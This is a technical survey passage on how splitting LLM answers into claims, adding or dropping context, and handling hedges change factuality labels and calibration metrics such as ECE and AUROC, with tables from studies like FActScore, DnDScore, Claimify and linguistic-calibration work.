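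## Context removed from a claim and added back

Splitting a sentence also separates each claim from the text around it. In the answer about Lena Varga, "She won the medal" means that Varga won the Brandt Medal in 1962. On its own, the claim could describe any woman who ever won any medal. Without the context, the confidence score and the verifier's label may be based on different interpretations of the claim, and the gap between them is then poor evidence about calibration.

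### How a claim loses its subject, time or topic

The meaning of a shortened claim depends on the context supplied with it. Resampling compares "She won the medal" with new answers to the original prompt, which are all about Varga, so "she" still refers to her. P(True) without any context gives the model only those four words, so the resulting probability has little to do with Varga. Among verifiers, the FActScore prompt names the subject of the biography and supplies a Wikipedia passage, whereas a web search for the claim could return results about anyone. Suppose Varga did win, and the model would give 0.9 to "Lena Varga won the Brandt Medal in 1962" but gives only 0.5 to the shortened claim. If a verifier that has the topic accepts it, the model looks underconfident because the claim was shortened.

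A missing topic is harder to notice than an unresolved pronoun. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, discuss the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. The claim seems complete, but if a search found Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, the verifier would reject the claim even though that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. Other omissions are harmless. A claim that "the court" secured Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore count missing context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict.

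The problem is less visible in biographies because nearly every claim is about the same person. In medical answers, claims often depend on a patient's situation, as in "Ice is good for this situation". For *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled the 75 claims that the FActScore prompt extracted from three such answers and found that 21 needed context from elsewhere. Three answers are too few for a reliable rate.

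Most later pipelines try to put the context back. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE, a search-based successor to FActScore, rewrites vague references in a separate step after extraction. VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need the extra step. The pipeline in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) resolves pronouns and incomplete names, and also restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison and adds presuppositions. It uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 2024 for all of this, so results from models of that period are still relevant to current work.

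### Molecular facts

Replacing a pronoun with a name may not be enough to identify the person a claim is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that describes her as a medallist at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim is false of the footballer, but a verifier may accept it because evidence about a different Ann Jansson supports it. If the confidence score is also based on the other woman, it will be high and match the verifier's verdict. The score then counts as well calibrated even though the answer misinforms its reader.

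Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria for a good rewrite. Let $I(c_i \mid x, r)$ be what claim $c_i$ means in the answer $r$ to prompt $x$. The first criterion, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim $m_i$, read alone, to be true under exactly the conditions that make $I(c_i \mid x, r)$ true. It must refer to the right people, places and events.

The second criterion, minimality, chooses among the rewrites that meet the first. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of those rewrites and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ the set of documents that fully support $m$, the best choice is

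$$m_i = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; |\mathcal{E}(m)|.$$

The rewrite should add the details that the most documents about the right person would confirm. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version that adds her date of birth and club, because many documents about her career omit them. For the same reason, "rugby player" identifies Jason Martin better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys". A claim that meets both criteria is called a molecular fact.

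Both criteria are ideals. Nobody can count every supporting document, and few rewrites meet the first criterion to the letter, because an added description has to be true as well. Gunjal and Durrett approximate the ideal with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo:

1. The model names the main subject of the claim and decides, from its own knowledge, whether several people or things share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. "Charles Osgood" needs one, while "Julius Robert Oppenheimer" does not.
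2. The model rewrites the claim with that type of detail, using the full answer as context.

The method assumes that at most one name in each claim is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson object that it forces the model to resolve every ambiguity and relies on the model's stored knowledge, which can introduce errors. The second prompt includes the answer, but if the answer never mentions a profession, the model has to find one elsewhere or guess.

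### Rewrites that add too much

Gunjal and Durrett ran a controlled test of how much harm unnecessary details could do, using 812 claims from ChatGPT answers in the Factcheck-Bench dataset. They compared a simple rewriting prompt with the more restrictive one from SAFE and did not include their own method.

One claim was "The album was released in 2018". The rewrite named the album, *Blackpink in Your Area*, but also called it a compilation album, which is a separate fact in the same answer. An inference model searched for such rewrites, which imply at least one other claim. A language model then wrote an article that supported the answer's other claims but left out the extra fact, and the verifier AlignScore checked the original and rewritten claims against that article. If the original passed and the rewrite failed, the added detail had changed the label.

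| Outcome | Simple prompt | SAFE prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite contains an extra fact and suitable evidence exists (share of all claims) | 23.4% | 8.5% |
| Label flips from supported to unsupported (share of all claims) | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| Flipped rewrites in which Gunjal and Durrett judged the addition unnecessary | 72.5% | 43.8% |
| Flips due to unnecessary additions (share of all claims) | 9.6% | 1.7% |

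The other flips came from necessary additions. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US" to be a usable claim, and evidence that leaves out the country should not count as support for the rewritten version.

For a biography with 35 claims, these rates would mean between 0.6 and 3.4 flipped labels. That is closer to an upper estimate than to a normal error rate, because the test used articles written to omit the added fact, and real evidence will often include it. But all the flips go from true to false, so if the confidence scores stay the same, each one makes the model look more overconfident.

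### People who share a name

An answer can also mix up several people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show a biography of Dick Hanley written by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It gives the birth year of a swimmer named Dick Hanley (1936) and the death year of another Dick Hanley, known for American football (1970). Wikipedia supports every claim, so the FActScore is 100%, even though the biography describes a man who never existed.

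Their test set, AmbigBio, contains 500 names from Wikipedia that belong to 4.6 people each on average. A model received five Wikipedia passages retrieved for a name and wrote a biography from them. To score the result, Chiang and Lee replaced FActScore with D-FActScore, which puts claims into the same group if a reader would think they describe the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the group against that person's page only. With $A_{y,g}$ for the claims in group $g$ of answer $y$, and $C_g^*$ for the matching page,

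$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{g} \sum_{a \in A_{y,g}} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_g^*].$$

Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see, per biography | People the facts came from, per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
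| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

An average confidence of 0.95 on the Llama biographies would match the first score almost exactly but exceed the second by about 17 points. Llama also drops from second place to third on the second score. ChatGPT's score drops less because it usually writes a separate biography for each person. Automated scoring gave a smaller gap for Llama, 9 points instead of 16, so automated studies may miss some of these mix-ups. All three models date from 2023.

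Gunjal and Durrett used 726 of these human-labelled claims to test whether rewriting helps. They used AlignScore to compare each claim with the Wikipedia page of every person who shared the name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, the support came from the right person's page.

| Rewriting method | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Mean words per claim |
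|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (atomic claims) | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three methods help, but the verifier still misses most false claims. The accuracies imply that about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported. The verifier flagged about 26 of these without rewriting and 45 with molecular facts, so about 71 were still labeled "supported". Measured against these labels, a confidence measure that correctly gave those 71 claims low scores would look underconfident.

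Rewriting also reduces one kind of error but increases another. Without it, 16.2% of all claims were true ones that matched several people's pages, and the three methods reduced this to between 7.9% and 12.0%. But the share of true claims that no page supported rose from 1.8% to between 2.8% and 4.8% (highest for molecular facts), probably because the pages lacked some of the added details.

The simple prompt has the best overall accuracy, so the case for molecular facts depends on results for unsupported claims and on minimality. In a manual review of 25 claims, where each claim counts for four percentage points, 52% of the molecular rewrites were minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt. SAFE never added too much context but left 76% of its claims ambiguous.

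### The same biographies with support rates from 33% to 62%

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, combined splitting and rewriting in different orders. They reused the biographies and the finest-grained decomposer from the 2024 comparison of decomposers, left the texts unchanged, and rewrote claims with the molecular facts method and GPT-4o mini. They also wrote DnD, a single prompt that returns each claim both with and without context.

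Two verifiers, both using the same 7-billion-parameter model, checked the claims. The FActScore verifier receives a claim and a Wikipedia passage. The DnDScore verifier also receives a version of the claim or sentence that includes its context, and is prompted to judge only the atomic claim.

| Claims under test | Context shown separately | Average support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | None | 33.0% |
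| Split, then rewritten | None | 46.0% |
| Rewritten, then split | None | 44.6% |
| DnD, version with context | None | 47.7% |
| Split only | Original sentence | 41.5% |
| Split only | Rewritten claim | 46.4% |
| DnD, version without context | DnD version with context | 51.6% |
| Rewritten, then split | Rewritten sentence | 61.5% |

A confidence measure that averaged 0.45 on these biographies would be 12 points too high in the first row, almost exact in the second and 16 points too low in the last.

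Part of the rise is a real correction. With the DnD claims, adding context to the claim itself changed about 16% of the verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved a pronoun, as when "She has appeared in several television series" became a claim about Susan Sarandon. Some of the changes to false were also improvements. For example, the verifier accepted that "she" wrote for "the school's newspaper", but after context was added, it rejected the claim that Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for the newspaper of Wesleyan University.

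An overly lenient verifier can also raise the rate. When DnDScore shows the context separately from the claim, 16.5% of verdicts change from false to true and 0.5% change from true to false. This could happen because the context clarifies what the claim's pronouns refer to, or because a small verifier treats the context as evidence, since it usually restates the claim. The comparison has no human labels to distinguish these explanations.

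One of the published examples supports the doubt. The verifier first rejected "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" and then accepted a version that called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier accepted a claim with a false detail, although Wanner and colleagues present this as a case where context helped.

Repeated context can also raise the rate. The decomposer turns the description added to a rewritten sentence into a separate claim, so the same easy fact about a person's profession may appear once for every sentence. This repetition seems to explain little of the 61.5%, though. The rate was still 59.2% after a filter removed near-duplicates and cut the list from 45 claims per biography to 24.

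### Tests with newer models

Metropolitansky and Larson used the stronger model GPT-4o and real search results. They extracted claims from 396 long Microsoft Copilot answers with four methods that all add some context: SAFE, VeriScore, DnD and their own, Claimify. For each claim $C$, GPT-4o wrote a version $C_{\max}$ with as much context as possible. The pipeline then searched for evidence on $C$ and $C_{\max}$ separately and compared the two verdicts.

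The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. With full context, 6.5% to 8.2% of claims lost support and another 4.4% to 5.9% gained it. Measured accuracy therefore fell by only 1 to 4 points, although about one verdict in eight changed.

For a further 7% to 10% of claims, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A page about a John Miller who designs buildings could support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect". The label is then correct by luck, so calibration figures do not reveal the problem.

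Not all of these flips are mistakes in $C$. The fullest version contains every available detail, so it sometimes violates minimality, and some claims may lose support for that reason alone. The test measures how sensitive the verdict is to context but does not show which verdict is right.

Models from 2026 rarely leave a pronoun unresolved. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested three decomposers with Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. According to two language-model judges, 97% to 99% of the claims from biographies could stand alone, as could 91% to 98% of those from LongFact. But the judges did not penalize ambiguity that was already in the source text, so the Dick Hanley biography could have passed. VeriScore's claims could stand alone most often, but a manual inspection found that it sometimes added information with no basis in the text. Better models have reduced missing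 referents more clearly than they have reduced the problems of shared names and excess detail.

### Showing the context to the model that scores the claim

The discussion so far has covered how context changes the labels. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* offers direct evidence on the scores by comparing P(True) for a claim shown alone with P(True) for the same claim shown with its context, which the paper defines as the source passage or the prompt that produced the answer. The published prompt puts the context under the heading "Topic" and includes an instruction not to use it to evaluate the statement. Both conditions use the same claims and labels, so any difference in ECE comes from the scores.

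The table gives the ECE without context, then with it.

| Model | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.326 → 0.355 | 0.143 → 0.119 | 0.192 → 0.125 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.302 → 0.248 | 0.204 → 0.157 | 0.240 → 0.206 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.293 → 0.265 | 0.161 → 0.139 | 0.187 → 0.172 |

Adding context lowers ECE in eight of the nine pairs, and the average falls from 0.228 to 0.198. AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, rises in seven pairs and stays the same in two. For Mistral on LongFact, it rises from 0.666 to 0.753.

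The exception is Llama 3 on biographies, where adding the context raises ECE by 0.029 and leaves AUROC at 0.745. Qwen2's AUROC on biographies does not change either, possibly because a request for a biography contains little more than the person's name, which most of the claims already include. On LongFact and WildHallu, the subject of a claim may be much harder to recover without the topic.

Because *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* already required claims to be self-contained, the improvement from adding the topic is larger than one might expect. Either some claims still lacked context or the topic helped the model retrieve what it had learned about a complete claim, but the experiment doesn't show which. Even with context, the ECE of every pair remains above 0.11, so missing context accounts for only part of the error. The models come from 2023 and 2024, and no one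 seems to have published the same comparison with newer ones.

### When the added detail is false

Added context can also be wrong, and as with any merged claim, one false detail makes the whole claim false. Wanner and colleagues give the example of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The claim "He began his wrestling career" is true, but the rewritten claim gave him another wrestler's legal name, and the FActScore verifier rejected it.

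This damages calibration if the confidence score doesn't fall too. With resampling, the score often will fall, because other answers are unlikely to repeat the wrong name. The low score then matches the false label, but a reader may take it as doubt about the wrestling career. P(True) and stated ratings fall only if the model recognizes the mistake. If the model that answers the question also believes the wrong detail, it may give a high score to a claim that was true before the rewrite and is now false.

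There is indirect evidence for the second outcome. In the question-answering experiments of *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), correct context made models more accurate and less uncertain, while misleading context led them to replace correct answers with confident wrong ones. The context accompanied a question instead of being written into a claim, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

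A decomposer often adds the same description to every claim about a person, so one error in the description can affect all of those claims. Suppose an answer makes ten true statements about Lena Varga, each with a confidence of 0.9, and the decomposer calls her "the Austrian chemist Lena Varga" in every claim. One word of that description is wrong and did not appear in the answer, so a strict verifier rejects all ten claims. If the confidence scores stay the same, ECE rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A verifier that ignores the description accepts all ten claims and leaves ECE at 0.1.

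Scores that use the surrounding answer can spread an error in a similar way. *IUQ* (2026) tests whether a model knows a claim or made it up to fit the preceding text. It questions the model without showing it the answer, then estimates how much the replies contradict the claim and all the claims before it. An early false claim can therefore lower the score of a later true one.

Keeping the context separate from the claim limits this problem. DnDScore accepted the claim about Fuerza Guerrera's career despite the wrong name in the context, because the verifier had to judge only the small claim. P(True) with context also keeps the two separate when estimating confidence. A matched evaluation would give the confidence measure and the verifier the same small claim and the same context, but neither study did this. Wanner and colleagues collected no confidence scores, and *Atomic Calibration* kept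 its labels fixed.

TriQua stores a core statement, such as France having a population of 64.5 million, and attaches its context as labelled details, such as the year 2026. The verifier checks the statement and details together but marks which part is wrong, and each part counts separately in the score. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, with Qwen3.5 397B as the model, the average distance from the human factuality score was 0.082 when parts were scored separately and 0.092 when one wrong detail failed the whole claim. The human score also counts small facts one by one, which favours the finer method. Liu and colleagues did not test whether confidence scores for the separate parts would be better calibrated.

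## Dropped qualifiers and hedges

Unlike decontextualization, which adds words to a claim, decomposition tends to remove them, often qualifiers such as a date, a condition or a source. Losing a qualifier may make a claim more or less likely to be true, depending on the qualifier and the rest of the sentence.

### Weaker and stronger claims

If claim A implies claim B, then B is true whenever A is true, and perhaps in other cases too. So

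$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \;\ge\; P(A).$$

Dropping "early" from "Lena Varga did early work on catalysts" leaves "Lena Varga did work on catalysts", which the original implies, so the shorter claim is at least as probable. If "early" was the only mistake, removing it makes the claim true and raises measured accuracy. But dropping "early" from "All her early work was on catalysts" leaves "All her work was on catalysts", which the original doesn't imply and which is less likely to be true because it covers more of her career.

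| Qualifier | Original claim | Shortened claim | Probability after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | She won the medal in 1962 | She won the medal | Same or higher |
| Quantity | She wrote 40 papers | She wrote papers | Same or higher |
| Approximation | She wrote about 40 papers | She wrote 40 papers | Same or lower |
| Condition | The disease is fatal if untreated | The disease is fatal | Same or lower |
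| Negated date | She did not win the medal in 1962 | She did not win the medal | Same or lower |
| Comparison | She was the first Hungarian chemist to win | She was the first chemist to win | Same or lower |
| Attribution | She reportedly won the medal | She won the medal | Either |
| Former status | She is a former minister | She is a minister | Either |

In the two rows about 1962, negation reverses the effect of dropping the date. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Varga won the medal at all and a 60% chance that she won it in 1962. Dropping the date raises the probability of the positive claim from 60% to 80% and lowers that of the negative claim from 40% to 20%.

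In the last two rows, neither claim implies the other. A newspaper can report an award that nobody gave or fail to report a real one. A former minister is normally not a minister now, so the shortened claim is usually false when the original is true.

Dropping qualifiers and hedges can make the same confidence scores look well or poorly calibrated. Suppose ten sentences each say that someone reportedly won a prize. All ten reports exist, but only six of the people won. A confidence of 0.9 for each sentence is close to the original claims' accuracy of 100%, but 30 points above the accuracy of the claims without "reportedly". Dropping dates can instead hide overconfidence about them. If all ten people won but four of the stated years are wrong, removing the years raises accuracy from 60% to 100%.

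### Why some deletions are safe

The event analysis that Wanner and colleagues adopted from Davidson explains why dropping a date or a place is usually safe. The properties of the event are joined by "and", so removing one leaves a statement that still follows:

$$\exists e\,[\text{winning}(e) \wedge \text{by}(e, \text{Varga}) \wedge \text{in}(e, 1962)] \;\Rightarrow\; \exists e\,[\text{winning}(e) \wedge \text{by}(e, \text{Varga})]$$

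The same reasoning covers many adverbs and phrases that describe how, where or with what somebody did something.

"Reportedly" applies to the whole statement rather than describing the event, as in $\text{Reported}(\exists e\,[\dots])$, which can be true even if no such event took place. Negation also applies to the whole statement, as in $\neg\exists e\,[\dots]$, so removing a property inside the brackets rules out more events and makes the claim stronger. "If untreated" makes the death depend on a condition. "Former" changes the meaning of "minister", so "former minister" can't be split into "is former" and "is a minister".

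Wanner and colleagues require the source sentence to support every claim the decomposer extracts, which rules out "won" when the sentence says "reportedly won". Prompting the decomposer can't guarantee this, so they recommend discarding any claim the sentence doesn't support. For their most fine-grained decomposer, this removed an average of 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography. Across all decomposers and models, the filter raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 comparisons, which suggests that Wikipedia often doesn't support the discarded claims either.

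The filter can't detect claims that have become too weak, because the original sentence still implies them. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the original sentence is that the American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes. The claim that the flag has "numerous stars and stripes" follows from this sentence, so it passes the filter, but it would also pass if the sentence had 60 stars in place of 50.

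### True claims with a false relation between them

Splitting can separate a medal from the reason for it, just as it can separate a medal from its year. Suppose the sentence "Varga won the Brandt Medal for her work on catalysts" becomes two claims, that she won the medal and that she worked on catalysts. Both could be true even if she won it for her work on polymers, so the sentence is at most as probable as the two claims together:

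$$P(\text{won it for catalysts}) \;\le\; P(\text{won it and worked on catalysts}).$$

Splitting a sentence can keep two facts but drop the claim that one is the reason for the other. If the model is right about each fact 90% of the time but right about the reason only half the time, a score of 0.9 for each fact is perfectly calibrated, but the evaluation leaves out how confident the model should have been in the reason. The same problem arises when splitting drops "because", "after", "despite" or "led to".

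One remedy is to state the relation in its own claim. In their later paper on context, Wanner and colleagues split a sentence saying that Liam Neeson "first gained recognition in the mid-1990s" for his starring role in *Schindler's List*. Their list of claims covers the decade, the role and the film separately, and also includes one saying that he gained recognition for this role in the mid-1990s. That claim preserves the link but repeats facts from the other claims.

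None of the published decompositions of this sentence keeps the word "first". If Neeson had already been well known in the 1980s, the original sentence would be false, but "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s" could still be true.

Automated checks can miss a lost relation too. In one example that Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed, the decomposer extracted the claims that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical. GPT-4o wrongly judged that together these covered the statement that music can stimulate the release of dopamine.

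### How much detail Claimify keeps

Metropolitansky and Larson designed their decomposer, Claimify, to handle ambiguity before it splits a sentence. It works in three stages, each with its own prompt:

1. Selection removes sentences with nothing to verify and rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part.
2. Disambiguation looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows several readings. It resolves them if the question and the preceding text would lead most readers to the same interpretation.
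3. Decomposition splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts most of the context it adds in square brackets.

If an ambiguity can't be resolved, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This happened to 3.2% of sentences with GPT-4o, 5.4% with Mistral Large and 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3. One such sentence began "According to CNN" and made two statements about solar power. The second was that solar power could dominate the US electricity grid within ten years, and it is unclear from the grammar whether CNN said this or the writer added it. A decomposer that guesses could credit CNN with something it never said or turn a reported opinion into the writer's own claim.

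To measure how much detail decomposers keep, Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o break each sentence into "elements", or distinct pieces of information, and label each one verifiable or unverifiable. The model then checked which elements appeared in the extracted claims. A good decomposer keeps the verifiable elements and leaves out the rest. Macro F1 combines success on both tasks into one score. Metropolitansky and Larson separately checked whether the source text implied each claim.

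| Decomposer | Claims that the source implies | Verifiable elements kept | Unverifiable elements left out | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 83.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 56.2% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 57.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 62.5% |

The first column alone is not enough to judge a method. Almost everything VeriScore extracted followed from the source, but it left out 44% of the verifiable elements. DnD kept the most, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the source. Claimify has the best balance in this test, though its lead over VeriScore in macro F1 shrinks from 21 points with GPT-4o to 0.1 points with Mistral Large or DeepSeek-V3. Handling ambiguity seems to help. Without the disambiguation stage, Claimify's macro F1 with GPT-4o fell from 83.7% to 75.9%, and the share of its claims that followed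 from the source fell from 99.0% to 98.3%.

The elements include facts of every kind, so these figures don't give a separate survival rate for dates, conditions or attributions. Metropolitansky and Larson manually reviewed 806 labels and disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, GPT-4o had wrongly marked an element as present. The elements can also lose information. One sentence said that a Google policy led to products such as Gmail. GPT-4o extracted that the policy led to some of Google's most popular products and that Gmail is one of Google's most popular products. These two elements don't establish that the policy led to Gmail.

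Deciding what counts as an error can be difficult. Metropolitansky and Larson reject an element stating that light always travels at a constant speed. The source called this "Einstein's recognition", and they argue that the element turns one person's view into a general fact. But "recognition", unlike "belief", normally implies that what is recognized is true, so a decomposer could reasonably extract the element.

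### What a hedge expresses

A hedge is a qualifier that expresses the speaker's uncertainty. Suppose the answer is "Varga won the medal, probably in 1962" and the extracted claim is "Varga won the medal in 1962". If the evaluation treats the claim as a plain assertion, it discards the uncertainty expressed in the answer.

The confidence expressed in the text is different from the model's confidence in the proposition. Researchers use P(True) or resampling to try to estimate the model's confidence, which it may have whether or not it writes "probably". They can compare either kind of confidence with the facts, or compare the two with each other.

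| Comparison | Property measured | Needs the hedge? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence and the facts | Ordinary claim-level calibration | No |
| Expressed confidence and the facts | Linguistic calibration | Yes |
| Expressed confidence and the model's confidence | Faithfulness | Yes |

A model's resampling confidence can match its accuracy even when its wording does not. If a model always states years without a hedge, has a resampling confidence of 0.6 in each and is right 60% of the time, its claim-level ECE is zero, but its answers give readers no sign that 40% of the years are wrong.

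### Scoring how decisive an assertion sounds

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure the third comparison in the table. They define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability that a reader would give it, judging only from the answer. For an answer $R$ with assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, faithfulness is

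$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\,\big|,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is decisiveness and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the model's own confidence. The score falls if the model hedges something it is sure of or sounds certain about something it doubts.

Their method removes the hedge from the assertion and records it as a number. In one example from the prompt, an answer begins with "I think" and names the *Criminal Minds* episode in which a character becomes a profiler. The extracted assertion leaves out "I think" and has a decisiveness of 0.8. To estimate confidence, the method samples 20 more answers and calculates the share that don't contradict the assertion. Gemini Ultra did the extraction and the comparisons. Its decisiveness scores for common hedges generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret such phrases, and on 100 examples its confidence scores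 had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

The main experiment used short answers to factual questions and averaged faithfulness with equal weight on every confidence level. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on this measure. With an ordinary prompt, the five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one dataset, but adding examples to the prompt lowered it to 0.53. Even 0.70 is weak, because a model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.75. Its average distance from evenly spread confidence values would be only 0.25.

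In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Rudner and Cohan (2025) tested a wider range of models, datasets and prompts. They found that models still largely failed at this task and that standard prompting helped only marginally. They applied the formula to answers with several assertions, such as "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which hedges only the second assertion.

When an answer contains several assertions, its faithfulness score depends on how they are split. Suppose an answer says that Varga was a Hungarian chemist who probably won the medal in 1962. The answer states her nationality and profession with full confidence, which matches the model's, but "probably" expresses 0.75 confidence in the award when the model's confidence is only 0.35. If "Hungarian chemist" is one assertion, faithfulness is $1 - 0.4/2 = 0.80$. If "Hungarian" and "chemist" are separate, it is $1 - 0.4/3 \approx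 0.87$, although the answer overstates confidence in the award by the same amount.

### Calibrating the reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, compare expressed confidence with the facts through its effect on a reader. Someone reads a long answer, later faces a related question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's probabilities are calibrated. In one version of the definition, let $\hat{a}$ be the answer that the reader considers most likely and $q$ its probability. Then

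$$P(\hat{a} \text{ is correct} \mid q = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \in [0,1].$$

This definition doesn't require a list of claims, so the size and wording of claims can't affect the result, which depends instead on the reader and the questions.

Band and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to include confidence statements in its answers, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". They rewarded text that helped a simulated reader assign a high probability to the correct answer. With human readers and trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.116, compared with 0.404 for a version trained only for factual accuracy. Both versions answered about 60% of questions correctly, so the improvement came almost entirely from the expressed confidence.

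They also measured ECE claim by claim on biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 split the text and assigned each claim a probability. It used the stated percentage if there was one, and otherwise a list of phrases from an earlier study of human readers, in which "likely" counted as 0.75 and "possible" as 0.3. For models without special training or prompts to express confidence, every claim counted as certain. The last column below treats every model's claims as certain, so its ECE is one minus accuracy.

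| Model | Claim accuracy | Published ECE | ECE if every claim counts as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained for factual accuracy | 39.9% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2, trained for linguistic calibration | 46.8% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Ignoring the confidence statements would nearly double the trained Llama's ECE, from 0.27 to 0.53. It would raise GPT-4's ECE by only 0.03, and more than half of GPT-4's improvement came from higher accuracy.

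Llama's accuracy gain may come partly from a higher proportion of less precise claims that are still objective and correct, which is how Band and colleagues explain it. A model can therefore reduce its risk of error by making less precise claims as well as by hedging, and both improve its claim-level figures.

### Whether to strip the hedge

There is a good case for removing hedges before verification. If a source says that Varga won in 1963, it isn't clear whether "She probably won in 1962" is false, because it may accurately describe the speaker's evidence. Confidence in a hedged claim is also hard to interpret. A model could assign a probability of 0.7 to 1962 being the right year and 0.95 to "probably in 1962" being an appropriate statement. The 0.95 would look overconfident if the verifier checked only the year. Resampling also works better without hedges, since "1962" and "I think it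 was 1962" are the same answer.

One reason to keep hedges is that readers may act on them. An evaluation that ignores them gives the same credit to "certainly in 1962" and "possibly in 1962", so training on it does not reward the model for expressing doubt. Dropping a negative hedge is worse, because "It is unlikely that she won" would become "She won", the opposite of what the answer suggested.

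Yona and colleagues and Band and colleagues both convert the hedge to a probability, which answers most of these objections if the verifier checks only the underlying claim. Band and colleagues calibrate the hedge to the facts, but Yona and colleagues argue that it should match the model's own confidence. One reason they give is that a model that can't tell its true claims from its false ones could be calibrated to the facts only by hedging them all equally. They also imagine a model that has learned a conspiracy theory and is highly confident in it. To be calibrated to the facts, this model would have to express doubt despite its high confidence. But a faithful statement of its confidence would mislead the reader, so calibration to the facts is more useful to someone who has to act on the answer.

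After converting a hedge to a number, the decomposer must still decide which claims the number applies to. In "She won the medal, probably in 1962", the doubt concerns only the year. If the decomposer assigns 0.75 to both "She won the medal" and "She won the medal in 1962", it understates the confidence the sentence expresses in the first claim. "Reportedly" is harder to handle because it expresses doubt and also indicates that a report exists. A number can represent the doubt, but the verifier can check the report only if the attribution stays in a claim.

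## Which claims are counted: invented, missing, trivial and repeated claims

Accuracy, ECE and AUROC are all averages over the claims the decomposer returns. If it adds, omits or repeats claims, these figures can change even though every other claim keeps its wording, confidence score and label.

### The same model with a longer list

Suppose one decomposer extracts 60 substantive claims about dates, awards and discoveries from a set of answers. The model gives each one a confidence of 0.85, and 39 of them (65%) are true. Another decomposer returns the same 60 claims plus 40 trivial ones, such as "Lena Varga was a person". All 40 are true, and the model gives each a confidence of 1.0.

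| Measure | 60 substantive claims | With 40 trivial claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 79% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 |

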